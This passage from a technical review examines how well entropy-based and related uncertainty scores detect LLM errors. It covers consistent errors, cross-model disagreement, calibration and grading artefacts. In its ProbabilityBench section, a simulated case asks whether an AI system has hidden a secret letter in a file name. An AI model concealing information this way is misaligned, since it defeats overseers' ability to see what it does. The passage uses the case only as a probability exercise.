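Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's greedy answer to a question, drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the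 larger models' errors.

The low temperature makes this definition fairly loose. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the only other answer 0.1. All 15 samples would repeat the wrong answer 21% of the time at temperature 1, but 83% of the time at temperature 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as consistent may therefore have had noticeable entropy at temperature 1.

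Tests by Pawar and colleagues, which included the newer GPT-5.4, suggest the same trend, though their grouping method may have merged answers that disagreed. Geva Pipek (2026) offers a possible explanation in *Position: Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, arguing that models have become more accurate on simple factual questions mostly by learning more facts, not by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't.

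Tan and colleagues also tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models (7 to 12 or 14 billion parameters) and two datasets.

| Method | Consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

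The result for semantic entropy on consistent errors largely follows from the definition. If all the samples for a wrong answer have the same meaning, its entropy is zero, and no right answer can have lower entropy. Suppose 90% of right answers also have zero entropy. Comparing the wrong answer with any of these gives a tie, which counts as half. The other 10% have higher entropy than the wrong answer, so those comparisons count as zero, and the AUROC is 0.45. An AUROC above 0.5 is possible only if the entropy calculation differs from the test that labelled the errors, for example by using other samples.

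The results for the other two methods do not follow from the definition. Token probabilities did little better than guessing. P(True), in which the model is asked whether its own answer is true, could still detect consistent errors to some extent, especially on trivia questions.

### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also give a wrong answer with high probability even though it answers the same question correctly in another setting. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, searched for such cases in versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Their procedure had three steps:

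1. They asked a factual question plainly, after three worked examples, and took one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. The model counted as knowing the answer only if all six matched the correct one exactly.
2. They asked again in a different setting. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students named Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the prompt contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong.
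3. They measured certainty in three ways, by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers that remained after the first step were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The figures exclude learned misconceptions by design, because a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia would fail the first step.

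"Certain" also overstates the model's confidence in some of these answers. For the base Mistral model in the child setting, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. At a probability just above 0.5, the model would give a different answer on almost half of all runs. The evidence is stronger for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The test of knowledge is also lenient. A correct answer with a probability of 0.7 and only one alternative would appear in all five samples 43% of the time, because the low temperature raises its probability to about 0.84.

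Any imperfect threshold classifies some wrong answers as certain, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether these errors were just noise. They took all the questions that a model answered wrongly with certainty in either setting and calculated the share that it answered wrongly with certainty in both. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the share was 27%, compared with 3.6% for random samples of the same size drawn from the model's errors. The other models showed the same pattern, so these errors depend at least partly on the question.

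*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested whether the first step identifies knowledge. The team used steering, which alters a model's internal activity in a way meant to favour correct answers. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% on questions a model had passed in the first step, but by less than 8% on questions it had consistently failed. This difference supports using the first step as a test of knowledge, since steering should help only if the model has learned the fact. The team found errors made with certainty, despite the model having learned the correct answer, in 9% to 43% of cases.

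These errors show that a low-entropy answer to one prompt may not carry over to another. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 when the question is asked plainly, and Sydney 0.95 when a child asks. The entropy is 0.29 bits for each prompt, but pooling the answers gives an even split and an entropy of 1 bit. Asking the question in several ways can therefore expose this kind of error, but not a misconception that the model repeats in every setting.

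### Sorting errors by consistency and token probability

Chauhan classifies wrong answers by the methods that could detect them. He compares three groups of methods. Consistency scores, including those based on semantic entropy, compare several samples. Token scores use the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. A judge is a language model that grades the answer. Splitting errors by consistency and by token probability gives four types, whose initials spell "DECK":

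| | Answers differ between samples | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: consistency scores and judges can detect it | Entrenched: only a judge can detect it |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: all three can detect it | Knotted: token scores and judges can detect it |

Drift can occur because some token scores average over the whole answer, which can hide the one uncertain token that decides it. Different answers can then all score high, even though the model cannot give each of them a high probability. A knotted error can occur when a model splits its probability among many wordings of the same wrong answer, so that each string is improbable.

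Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with four sets of short questions. He sampled five answers per question and chose the boundaries between the types separately for each model and dataset. Between 53% and 87% of answers about well-known subjects were classed as entrenched, compared with 13% to 31% for obscure subjects. For these, confabulation was the most common type, at 38% to 50%.

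These percentages appear to cover all answers, including right ones, so they are not rates of consistent error. Correct answers about famous people are usually consistent and probable too, which may account for much of the difference. Also, only 45 questions were about well-known subjects.

The results on the SelfAware dataset come closer to measuring errors, because Chauhan used 500 of its questions that have no known answer. The three models still gave confident, invented answers 88% to 93% of the time. For Llama, 62% of all answers were in the entrenched cell, so at least 59% of its wrong answers were too. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini were higher, at about 72% and 71%, but they are weak evidence of consistency. Chauhan scored these two models' consistency by checking whether answers matched word for word. The score was zero for every question, so the threshold could not separate consistent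 answers from varied ones, and all of them ended up in the "agree" column. Whether an answer counted as entrenched therefore depended only on token probability.

All three groups of methods did poorly on these questions. With GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and P(True) had an AUROC of 0.33, compared with 0.68 on TriviaQA. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot and recommends that systems identify unanswerable questions before scoring the answers. The exact AUROCs are uncertain because each model gave only 36 to 60 correct responses, meaning those in which it did not invent an answer.

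### Is a measure of consistency blind to facts?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that the whole approach is mistaken. They compare most current methods to clustering algorithms, which group similar items without being told the right groups. Semantic entropy does this openly by grouping answers by meaning. Methods that use a network of similarities do it indirectly, by estimating how many separate clusters the network contains. Chen and colleagues also include P(True), on the grounds that it tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal states associated with confidence.

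A clustering algorithm can measure how tightly items are grouped but not whether the groups correspond to anything real. Chen and colleagues infer from this that these methods measure only internal consistency and are "fundamentally blind to factual reality". Their criticism does not cover the entropy of single tokens, ensembles of separately trained models, or classifiers trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong.

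Semantic entropy is calculated only from the model's answers, so the score would not change if Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow. The score can still carry information about whether the answers are correct, because training connects them to facts, though less reliably than a thermometer's mercury responds to the temperature of a room. Consistency is evidence of correctness as long as right answers are consistent more often than wrong ones.

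Suppose that 90% of a model's right answers are consistent, but only 30% of its wrong ones. If a fraction a of all answers are right, the share of consistent answers that are right is

0.9a / (0.9a + 0.3(1 − a)).

| Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when varied |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 73% |
| 80% | 92% | 36% |
| 50% | 75% | 13% |
| 20% | 43% | 3% |

In every row, consistency raises the chance that an answer is right. A consistent answer deserves considerable trust if the model is usually right, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right if the model is right only 20% of the time, as might happen on an unfamiliar subject. The AUROC is 0.80 in every row because it does not depend on accuracy, so users can't judge from a good AUROC on a benchmark how far to trust a consistent answer to their own questions.

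Chen and colleagues argue that consistency is not a good enough guide, because high average scores come mostly from easy cases, in which a model is wrong and visibly uncertain, while the most dangerous errors pass undetected. Their conclusion holds among consistent answers but not across all answers. In the 80% row, 8% of the consistent answers are wrong, and semantic entropy can't separate them from the rest because all consistent answers score zero.

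The same example shows what may happen as models improve. In the 80% row, 6% of all answers are consistent errors and 14% are varying errors. Suppose a larger model still makes consistent errors on 6% of questions but varying errors on only 4%, in line with the trend that Tan and colleagues found. Its accuracy is then 90%. If its right answers are still consistent 90% of the time, entropy becomes worse at finding errors, with the AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.65. Yet 93% of the answers with zero entropy are right, slightly more than before. Chauhan's best consistency scores on TriviaQA fit this pattern, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B but only 0.65 for GPT-4o.

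The argument is weaker for P(True). Chen and colleagues show that internal states with high and low P(True) form separate regions in Qwen2.5 32B, but a method that detected true answers perfectly could produce the same separation. In Tan and colleagues' tests, P(True) scored as high as 0.75 on consistent errors, which would be surprising if it measured only consistency. Chen and colleagues' data also suggest that the methods differ. They compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain, and divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. For semantic entropy and P(True), the result was 0.08, barely above the 0.05 expected from two random lists.

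Some Bayesians would object that an uncertainty score should measure a model's degree of belief, so a low score is accurate when the model is confident in a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between belief and correctness but argue that a safety warning is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. They add that researchers already judge the scores by this standard whenever they calculate an AUROC against correct answers.

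To make evaluation stricter, they propose measuring how many errors a method catches while flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This may not achieve their aim, because such a strict threshold flags only the most uncertain answers and could reward a method that finds obvious confabulations. They also suggest calculating the AUROC only among answers with low uncertainty, which tests the detection of confident errors more directly.

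### Comparing answers across models

If one model always answers Sydney, another model may disagree. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use such disagreement as a warning. Unlike a traditional ensemble, their method requires no extra training, since it uses existing models from different developers, and it needs only the text of the answers. If s is the similarity of two answers in meaning, from 0 to 1, they calculate

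AU = 1 − average s between pairs of the model's own answers

TU = 1 − average s between the model's answers and those of a set of comparison models

EU = TU − AU.

AU, TU and EU stand for aleatoric, total and epistemic uncertainty, although ignorance can also cause the spread that AU measures. The table shows the calculation for a single comparison model, with a similarity of 1 when two answers name the same city and 0 when they name different cities.

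| Model's answers | Comparison model's answers | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sydney | Always Canberra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half Sydney, half Canberra | Always Canberra | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always Canberra | Always Canberra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Sydney | Always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EU is most useful when the model's own answers agree, because AU is then zero and any difference from the other models appears in EU. In the second row, AU already signals uncertainty, and subtracting it from TU cancels the disagreement with the comparison model. EU can even be negative. If the model names Canberra 60% of the time, AU is 0.48 and TU is 0.40, so EU is −0.08. EU alone is therefore a poor measure of ignorance, and Hamidieh and colleagues recommend TU as the overall score.

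They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The ten tasks were seven sets of questions, grade-school mathematics, translation from German and summarising news articles. To make the comparison fair, they calculated both AU and TU from ten answers, using ten from one model for AU and two from each of the five models for TU.

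On average across the models, TU had a higher AUROC than AU on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), 0.14 on conversational questions, and 0.13 on translation. For Mistral, TU's average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of the other methods tested. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

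As the table suggests, the gain came from answers the model gave consistently. When Hamidieh and colleagues divided all the answers into thirds by AU, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones in the most consistent third, but the difference shrank as AU rose. Even among the most consistent 5% of answers, EU was significantly higher for the wrong ones. Some earlier methods use a second model only when the first one's answers vary, so they skip the cases where a second model helps most.

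Disagreement between models can also cause false alarms. If only one model answers correctly, the others' mistakes raise its uncertainty score. If a question has several good answers, models may disagree without any of them being wrong. EU worked best on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly, and worst on summaries, which can differ widely and still be acceptable.

### Errors that the models share

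If every model names Sydney, both EU and TU are zero. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when models have similar training data or architectures. Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, may show this. TU improved the AUROC only slightly. On the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy was 73% using TU and 75% using AU, although TU did better when accuracy was averaged over all such cut-offs. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to the many valid ways of answering these questions. Shared misconceptions would also limit the gain, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

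Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Asking the Llama model as well would therefore produce a different answer at least some of the time on about 90% of these questions. This is much more promising than the result from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who found that repeated training runs of one architecture shared most of their error, though they measured next-token predictions rather than answers to questions.

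Still, 9.6% does not show that the two models' errors are independent. If the larger model made consistent errors on 5% of all questions, independence would mean that it was consistently wrong on at most 5% of the questions the smaller model gets consistently wrong, and that it gave the same wrong answer on even fewer. The figure also comes from pairing a model with a much larger one, which presumably answers more questions correctly. Two equally capable models might share more errors.

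Tan and colleagues also trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. This helped detect consistent errors even when the second model was smaller. For Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. The smaller model alone did no better than the original, so the gain suggests that the two models' mistakes partly differ.

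Judges from other developers were less useful on Chauhan's unanswerable questions. They identified the invented answers little better than chance, with AUROCs of at most 0.58. A second model can correct the first only if it has learned something the first has not, and these questions had no answer to learn.

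## Using entropy as a confidence or reliability score

A developer who wants to warn users about doubtful answers has to use each answer's entropy to decide, for example, whether to show the answer, withhold it or send it to a person for checking. Entropy is a different quantity from confidence, which is the probability that the answer is right, and estimating confidence from entropy requires graded answers from a similar setting.

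### Entropy and the probability of being right

Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia and divides the other 0.1 equally among 100 towns. Its entropy is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 100 × 0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) = 0.137 + 0.997 = 1.13 bits.

An even split between Canberra and Sydney has an entropy of only 1 bit, so it would rank as more reliable by entropy, even though its top answer has a probability of just 0.5.

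Even for a calibrated model, entropy alone does not determine how likely the top answer is to be right. At an entropy of 1 bit, that chance is at least 50%, but it can be as high as 91% with 100 alternatives and 95% with 50,000. Entropy determines the top probability only when a question has exactly two possible answers. An entropy of 0.47 bits then always means probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and entropy and top probability rank questions in the same order of confidence.

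Entropy also describes the whole distribution, not the answer the user sees. Shorinwa and colleagues note that some researchers use "confidence" only for a particular answer and treat uncertainty as independent of that answer, while many others use the two terms interchangeably.

An entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 looks like a probability but may not match the real accuracy. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts semantic entropy into a confidence that equals 1 at zero entropy and falls towards 0 as entropy grows. This serves its purpose of putting different scores on a common scale while keeping the questions in the same order, but many formulas would do the same. At 2 bits, 1/(1 + H) gives 0.33 and 1/(1 + H)² gives 0.11. Both formulas rank the questions identically, so they have the same AUROC, and the entropy alone can't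 show which is closer to the real accuracy.

### From an entropy to an error rate

A developer can estimate the error rate for each range of entropy by grading a sample of answers, sorting them by entropy and counting the mistakes in each range. The table shows invented results for 1,000 answers. The last column shows the results for a harder topic where half of all answers are wrong, assuming right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of entropies.

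| Entropy | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Error rate on the harder topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 600 | 48 | 8% | 23% |
| Above 0, up to 1 bit | 250 | 75 | 30% | 59% |
| Above 1 bit | 150 | 105 | 70% | 89% |

The AUROC is 0.79 on both topics, but a developer who applied the first topic's error rates to the harder topic would underestimate the error rate at zero entropy by a factor of nearly three. The first topic's rates are also only estimates. With 150 answers in the last row, the 95% margin of error there is about 7 percentage points.

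Other changes alter the entropies themselves. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the entropy of a 0.9/0.1 split between two answers from 0.47 to 0.81 bits, so a system that withholds answers above 0.5 bits would now withhold its answer. Training on human ratings can lower entropy without adding knowledge, so error rates have to be measured again for each new version of a model. Sequence entropy also tends to rise with length, so error rates measured on short answers do not apply to long ones.

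### Moving a threshold to new questions

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds transfer. They chose thresholds for 19 uncertainty scores using 500 questions from a trivia dataset, a set of real Google searches, or a set of grade-school maths problems, then tested them on 1,000 questions from the trivia dataset. For targets from 0% to 100%, they compared the share of wrong answers each threshold was meant to catch with the share it caught. The table gives the average gap for five of the scores, where 0.05 means five percentage points.

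| Score | Llama 3 8B, set on trivia | Llama 3 8B, set on maths | GPT-4o mini, set on trivia | GPT-4o mini, set on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Entropy over strings, adjusted for length | 0.032 | 0.101 | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.047 | 0.173 | 0.076 | 0.115 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.142 |

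Semantic entropy was one of three scores that stayed accurate in every setting. P(True) missed its target by a quarter on average when the model was Llama and the thresholds came from maths problems. This is good evidence that semantic entropy stays accurate when the questions change, but it doesn't cover changes in model or temperature.

It also concerns the share of wrong answers that a system catches, not the error rate among the answers it lets through. In the invented example, withholding every answer with entropy above zero bits catches 79% of the wrong answers on both topics, so the threshold transfers perfectly by this test, but the error rate among the remaining answers rises from 8% on one topic to 23% on the other.

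Bakman and colleagues also varied the prompts. Typos and earlier chat had little effect on most scores, but an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation made many scores worse at detecting errors, especially those based on GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. Scores based on agreement between sampled answers were less affected. A developer who adds such an instruction to improve the tone could therefore make error detection worse without noticing.

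More elaborate corrections can also become unreliable when the data changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested methods that adjust a model's confidence using agreement between its answers. The method that relied on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than the unadjusted token probabilities when it was transferred from one set of maths problems to another. The paper concludes that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes across datasets. Another version, which learned its first step from data, transferred better. When the language of the questions changed, it had an expected calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, although its mathematical guarantee no longer applied.

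### How grading can inflate a detection score

To calculate an AUROC, researchers have to know which answers are right, and many have checked this with a program that compares each answer's words with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest series of words that appear in both in the same order. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines the proportions of the answer and the reference that this series covers. Researchers commonly count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3.

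If the reference is the single word "Canberra", an answer of L words that includes it scores 2/(L + 1). "The capital is Canberra" scores 0.4 and passes. "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.25 and fails, as does every correct answer of six words or more. But the wrong date "5 October 1998" scores 0.67 against the reference "1 October 1998" and passes.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) examined how much this affects published results. They collected answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from three datasets. They graded each answer with ROUGE-L and again with GPT-4o mini, which compared its meaning with that of the reference answer. Three people then graded 200 of the Mistral answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. These graders judged 74% of the answers that GPT-4o mini marked wrong to be wrong,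 compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. The difference would probably be smaller in a random sample, since the two methods agree on the easy cases.

The choice of grader changed which uncertainty score came out best. These are average AUROCs over the three datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
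| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |

Eigenscore, which measures how much a model's internal activity varies between samples, beat semantic entropy under ROUGE-L but lost to it under GPT-4o mini. Perplexity fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on real Google searches. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower figure, but relative to the starting value it is 31%. For Llama, three of the four scores in the table rose, some only slightly.

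Answer length explains part of the inflation. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and ROUGE-L marked every answer of more than 100 tokens as wrong, even the correct ones. An uncertainty score that rises with length will therefore match ROUGE-L's marks on long answers, which raises its AUROC even if neither measures correctness. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which added no information, the AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on the Google questions.

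The correlation between length and Eigenscore was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while for semantic entropy it was 0.44 and 0.63. For perplexity it was 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral, so the same score can rise with length in one model and fall in another.

Janiak and colleagues also tested answer length as a reliability score, with GPT-4o mini as the grader and five worked examples in each prompt. The average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did better on average, but length matched or beat it in two of the six combinations of model and dataset. An AUROC of 0.73 is therefore weak evidence for a method if the study doesn't compare it with length.

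Better grading reduces these problems but may not eliminate them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias shared by the uncertainty score and the grader distorts the AUROC in a consistent direction, so testing on more examples does not correct it. For example, a language model used as a grader might favour a certain writing style, and the stated confidence of the model being tested might vary with that same style.

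### What a single outcome cannot show

Even perfect grading cannot show whether the probability for one question was right. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, another gives 0.9, and it rains, both forecasts are consistent with the outcome. Researchers therefore compare the average forecast with how often the event happens over many cases, but a forecaster who ignores the day's weather and always gives the yearly average also does well on this test.

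*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using simulated cases whose exact probabilities can be calculated. Each case has a short memo and a yes-or-no question about whether a journal will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debts, or whether an AI system has hidden a secret letter in a file name. The memo reveals only some of the factors that determine the outcome. The exact probability is therefore the share of situations fitting the memo in which the answer is yes, with each situation weighted by how likely it is.

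In the file-name cases, the system hides the letter half the time, always at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the memo says that the secret letter is one of eight, and the file name has one of those eight at the relevant position. If the system hid the letter, this match was certain. If it did not, a random letter would match with probability 8/26. The probability that it hid the letter is thus

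1 / (1 + 8/26) = 0.765.

A model that outputs a probability of 0.9 has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the true distribution on this case. Nobody could calculate this from real data, which would record only whether the system had hidden the letter.

Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, each with 25 solved cases in the prompt. Eight were ordinary language models that had to write a probability. The other eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly and generate little or no text. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on journal decisions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the other two subjects. Decision models were much cheaper and accounted for ten of the fourteen instances in which no rival was both cheaper and more accurate.

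Extra examples did not always help. On journal decisions, going from no solved cases to 50 lowered the KL divergence of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. A model that always reported the overall acceptance rate of 24% would be perfectly calibrated. Based on the published entropies, its divergence would be about 0.36 nats, which is better than Luna's with 50 examples.

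Dai and colleagues also used the exact probabilities to test an estimate of multicalibration error, which is the largest calibration gap across many subgroups, with each gap weighted by the subgroup's size. The true probabilities have an error of zero, but the estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried. This is because observed frequencies differ slightly from the true probabilities by chance, and taking absolute values turns every difference into a positive error.

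The expected calibration error has the same weakness, although Dai and colleagues did not test it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 events. The observed frequency will differ from 0.8 by 0.03 on average, or by about 0.10 if there are ten events. A small calibration error on a small test may therefore be noise.

Another common estimate, of the lowest error rate any predictor could reach, was often too high. Two standard methods estimate this rate from how often similar cases have different outcomes. Even with 4,000 cases, the whole range they estimated often lay above the true value. Someone relying on such an estimate would blame chance for errors a better model could avoid, mistaking epistemic uncertainty for aleatoric uncertainty.

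These tests score reported probabilities for two-outcome questions, in memos built from fixed phrases. They do not measure how well entropy predicts whether freely written answers are correct, but the difficulties they reveal in estimating calibration apply to any score a developer converts into a probability.

### Comparisons with self-evaluation and judges

Entropy is competitive with the main alternatives for ranking answers by reliability. Semantic entropy outperformed P(True) in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. In Goloburda and colleagues' tests, it did worse than a model's stated probability only on questions with one answer.

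Token entropy takes the least compute of the options because it requires only one generated answer. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods on ten models and eight sets of questions. Their own method combines an answer's average token entropy with its highest. It ranks each value against the token entropies of a set of reference answers, then takes the geometric mean of the two ranks. For example, if the average is higher than 60% of the reference values and the maximum is higher than 98%, the score is √(0.60 × 0.98) = 0.77. Including the maximum helps reveal a single uncertain token that the average would hide.

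The table gives the average AUROC over the eight sets of questions, calculated from the published results for two of the models.

| Method | Answers needed | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average and maximum token entropy | 1 | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 1 | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy, from string probabilities | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Semantic entropy, from counts | Several | 0.655 | 0.624 |
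| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |
| Embedding regression | Graded examples | 0.670 | 0.647 |

For GPT-4o mini, a single answer gave a better warning of unreliability than several sampled answers. The advantage over semantic entropy was especially large on grade-school maths (0.669 against 0.536) and SQuAD (0.744 against 0.602). Across all ten models, the combined score was not significantly different from the best methods and was significantly better than eight of the sixteen others. By elimination, those eight include P(True).

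The combination improved on simple length-normalised entropy by only about 0.005 for both models in the table, so nearly all of the benefit comes from plain token entropy. Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference set and to calculate the AUROC, which may slightly inflate their method's score. AUROC also does not test their claim that a threshold can carry over from one model or task to another. With average AUROCs below 0.7, none of these methods is accurate enough to replace checking the answers.

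Results are less favourable on very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three subjects. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer gave the highest AUROC, 0.688, followed by agreement among five samples, at 0.638. Semantic entropy and a language-model judge both tended to give higher warning scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. After Cherif reversed the semantic-entropy scores, they had the lowest calibration error, 0.083, but a user without graded answers would not know to reverse them.

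Mixing the subjects may also have contributed to the reversal. Error rates differed by a factor of 37 between subjects, and the overall AUROC compares wrong answers in one subject with right answers in another. If the subject with the fewest errors also had the most varied wording, entropy would look reversed overall even if higher entropy predicted errors within each subject.

A system can also use uncertainty scores to decide when to consult a stronger model. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled five answers to each question from models with up to about a billion parameters and passed the question to a larger model when semantic entropy was high. In the best result, accuracy rose from 15% to 65% on school science questions. However, each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and the gain may come mostly from the larger model. Comparing the method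 with passing on the same number of randomly chosen questions would show how much entropy contributed. The method used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

Mudgal also reports that token entropy was almost zero in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, whether the answers were right or wrong, and concludes that token entropy is useless for such small models. These near-zero entropies are hard to reconcile with the sampled answers. In one example, a model chose option D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability near 1, nearly every sample would have been D. The measured entropies may therefore describe a different distribution from the one the program sampled.

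No single score performed best in every setting, but Bakman and colleagues found that averaging several noticeably improved error detection. Averaging takes little extra computation if the system has already sampled the answers.

### Access to token probabilities

Anyone can calculate token entropy for a model with published weights, but for a closed model, the calculation depends on what the provider returns. Villani and colleagues obtained token probabilities for GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, and they note that some providers return none.

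Discrete semantic entropy, stated confidence and judges need only text, so they work with any model. To replace a closed model's token entropy, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests feeding its answer into an open model and calculating the entropy there. This measures the open model's uncertainty rather than the closed model's. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia. If the closed model gives Canberra nearly all the probability but the open model splits it between Canberra and Sydney, the result is a false alarm. If both models give Sydney nearly all the probability, the method misses the error. A decision model's probability can't replace token entropy either, because it applies to the question the developer poses, not to the text another model wrote.

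The table lists what each measure requires and what a developer can conclude from it.

| Measure | Requires | Supports | Does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | One answer with token probabilities | A cheap ranking of similar answers from one model | Whether the uncertain token affects the meaning |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a way to group them | A warning that answers vary in meaning | Errors that the model repeats every time |
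| Top answer's probability | Token probabilities or many samples | The chance of being right, if the model is calibrated on such questions | How the remaining probability is divided |
| Stated confidence or P(True) | One more prompt | A ranking that also works for some repeated errors | An error rate on a new kind of question |
| Entropy matched to error rates | Hundreds of graded answers | An error rate for the same model, settings and kind of question | An error rate after any of these change |
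| KL divergence from the truth | Exact probabilities, usually from a simulation | How far each prediction is from the best possible one | Performance on real questions |

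## What internal signals of uncertainty track

A language model computes next-token probabilities through dozens of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states, and the last list determines the probabilities from which researchers calculate entropy. The activations therefore contain all the information in token entropy, and they may contain more. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.99 as Australia's capital, its entropy is as low as if it had given Canberra 0.99, but the activations behind the two answers could differ in a way that marks one as poorly supported.

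### What a linear probe can learn

The usual tool for finding such a difference is a linear probe, a small formula that researchers fit to the activations without changing the model. If h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, the probe calculates

score = σ(w · h + b),

where w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers record h for many questions, give each question a label, and choose the w and b that best predict the labels.

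The label determines what the probe can find. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital in every sample, and answers another question correctly in every sample. If the label is entropy, both questions count as "low", and a perfect probe gives them the same score. A probe trained on entropy can at best reproduce entropy. (It may improve on an estimate from ten samples, because fitting many questions averages out the sampling noise, but it then approaches the exact entropy of the model's answers and nothing more.)

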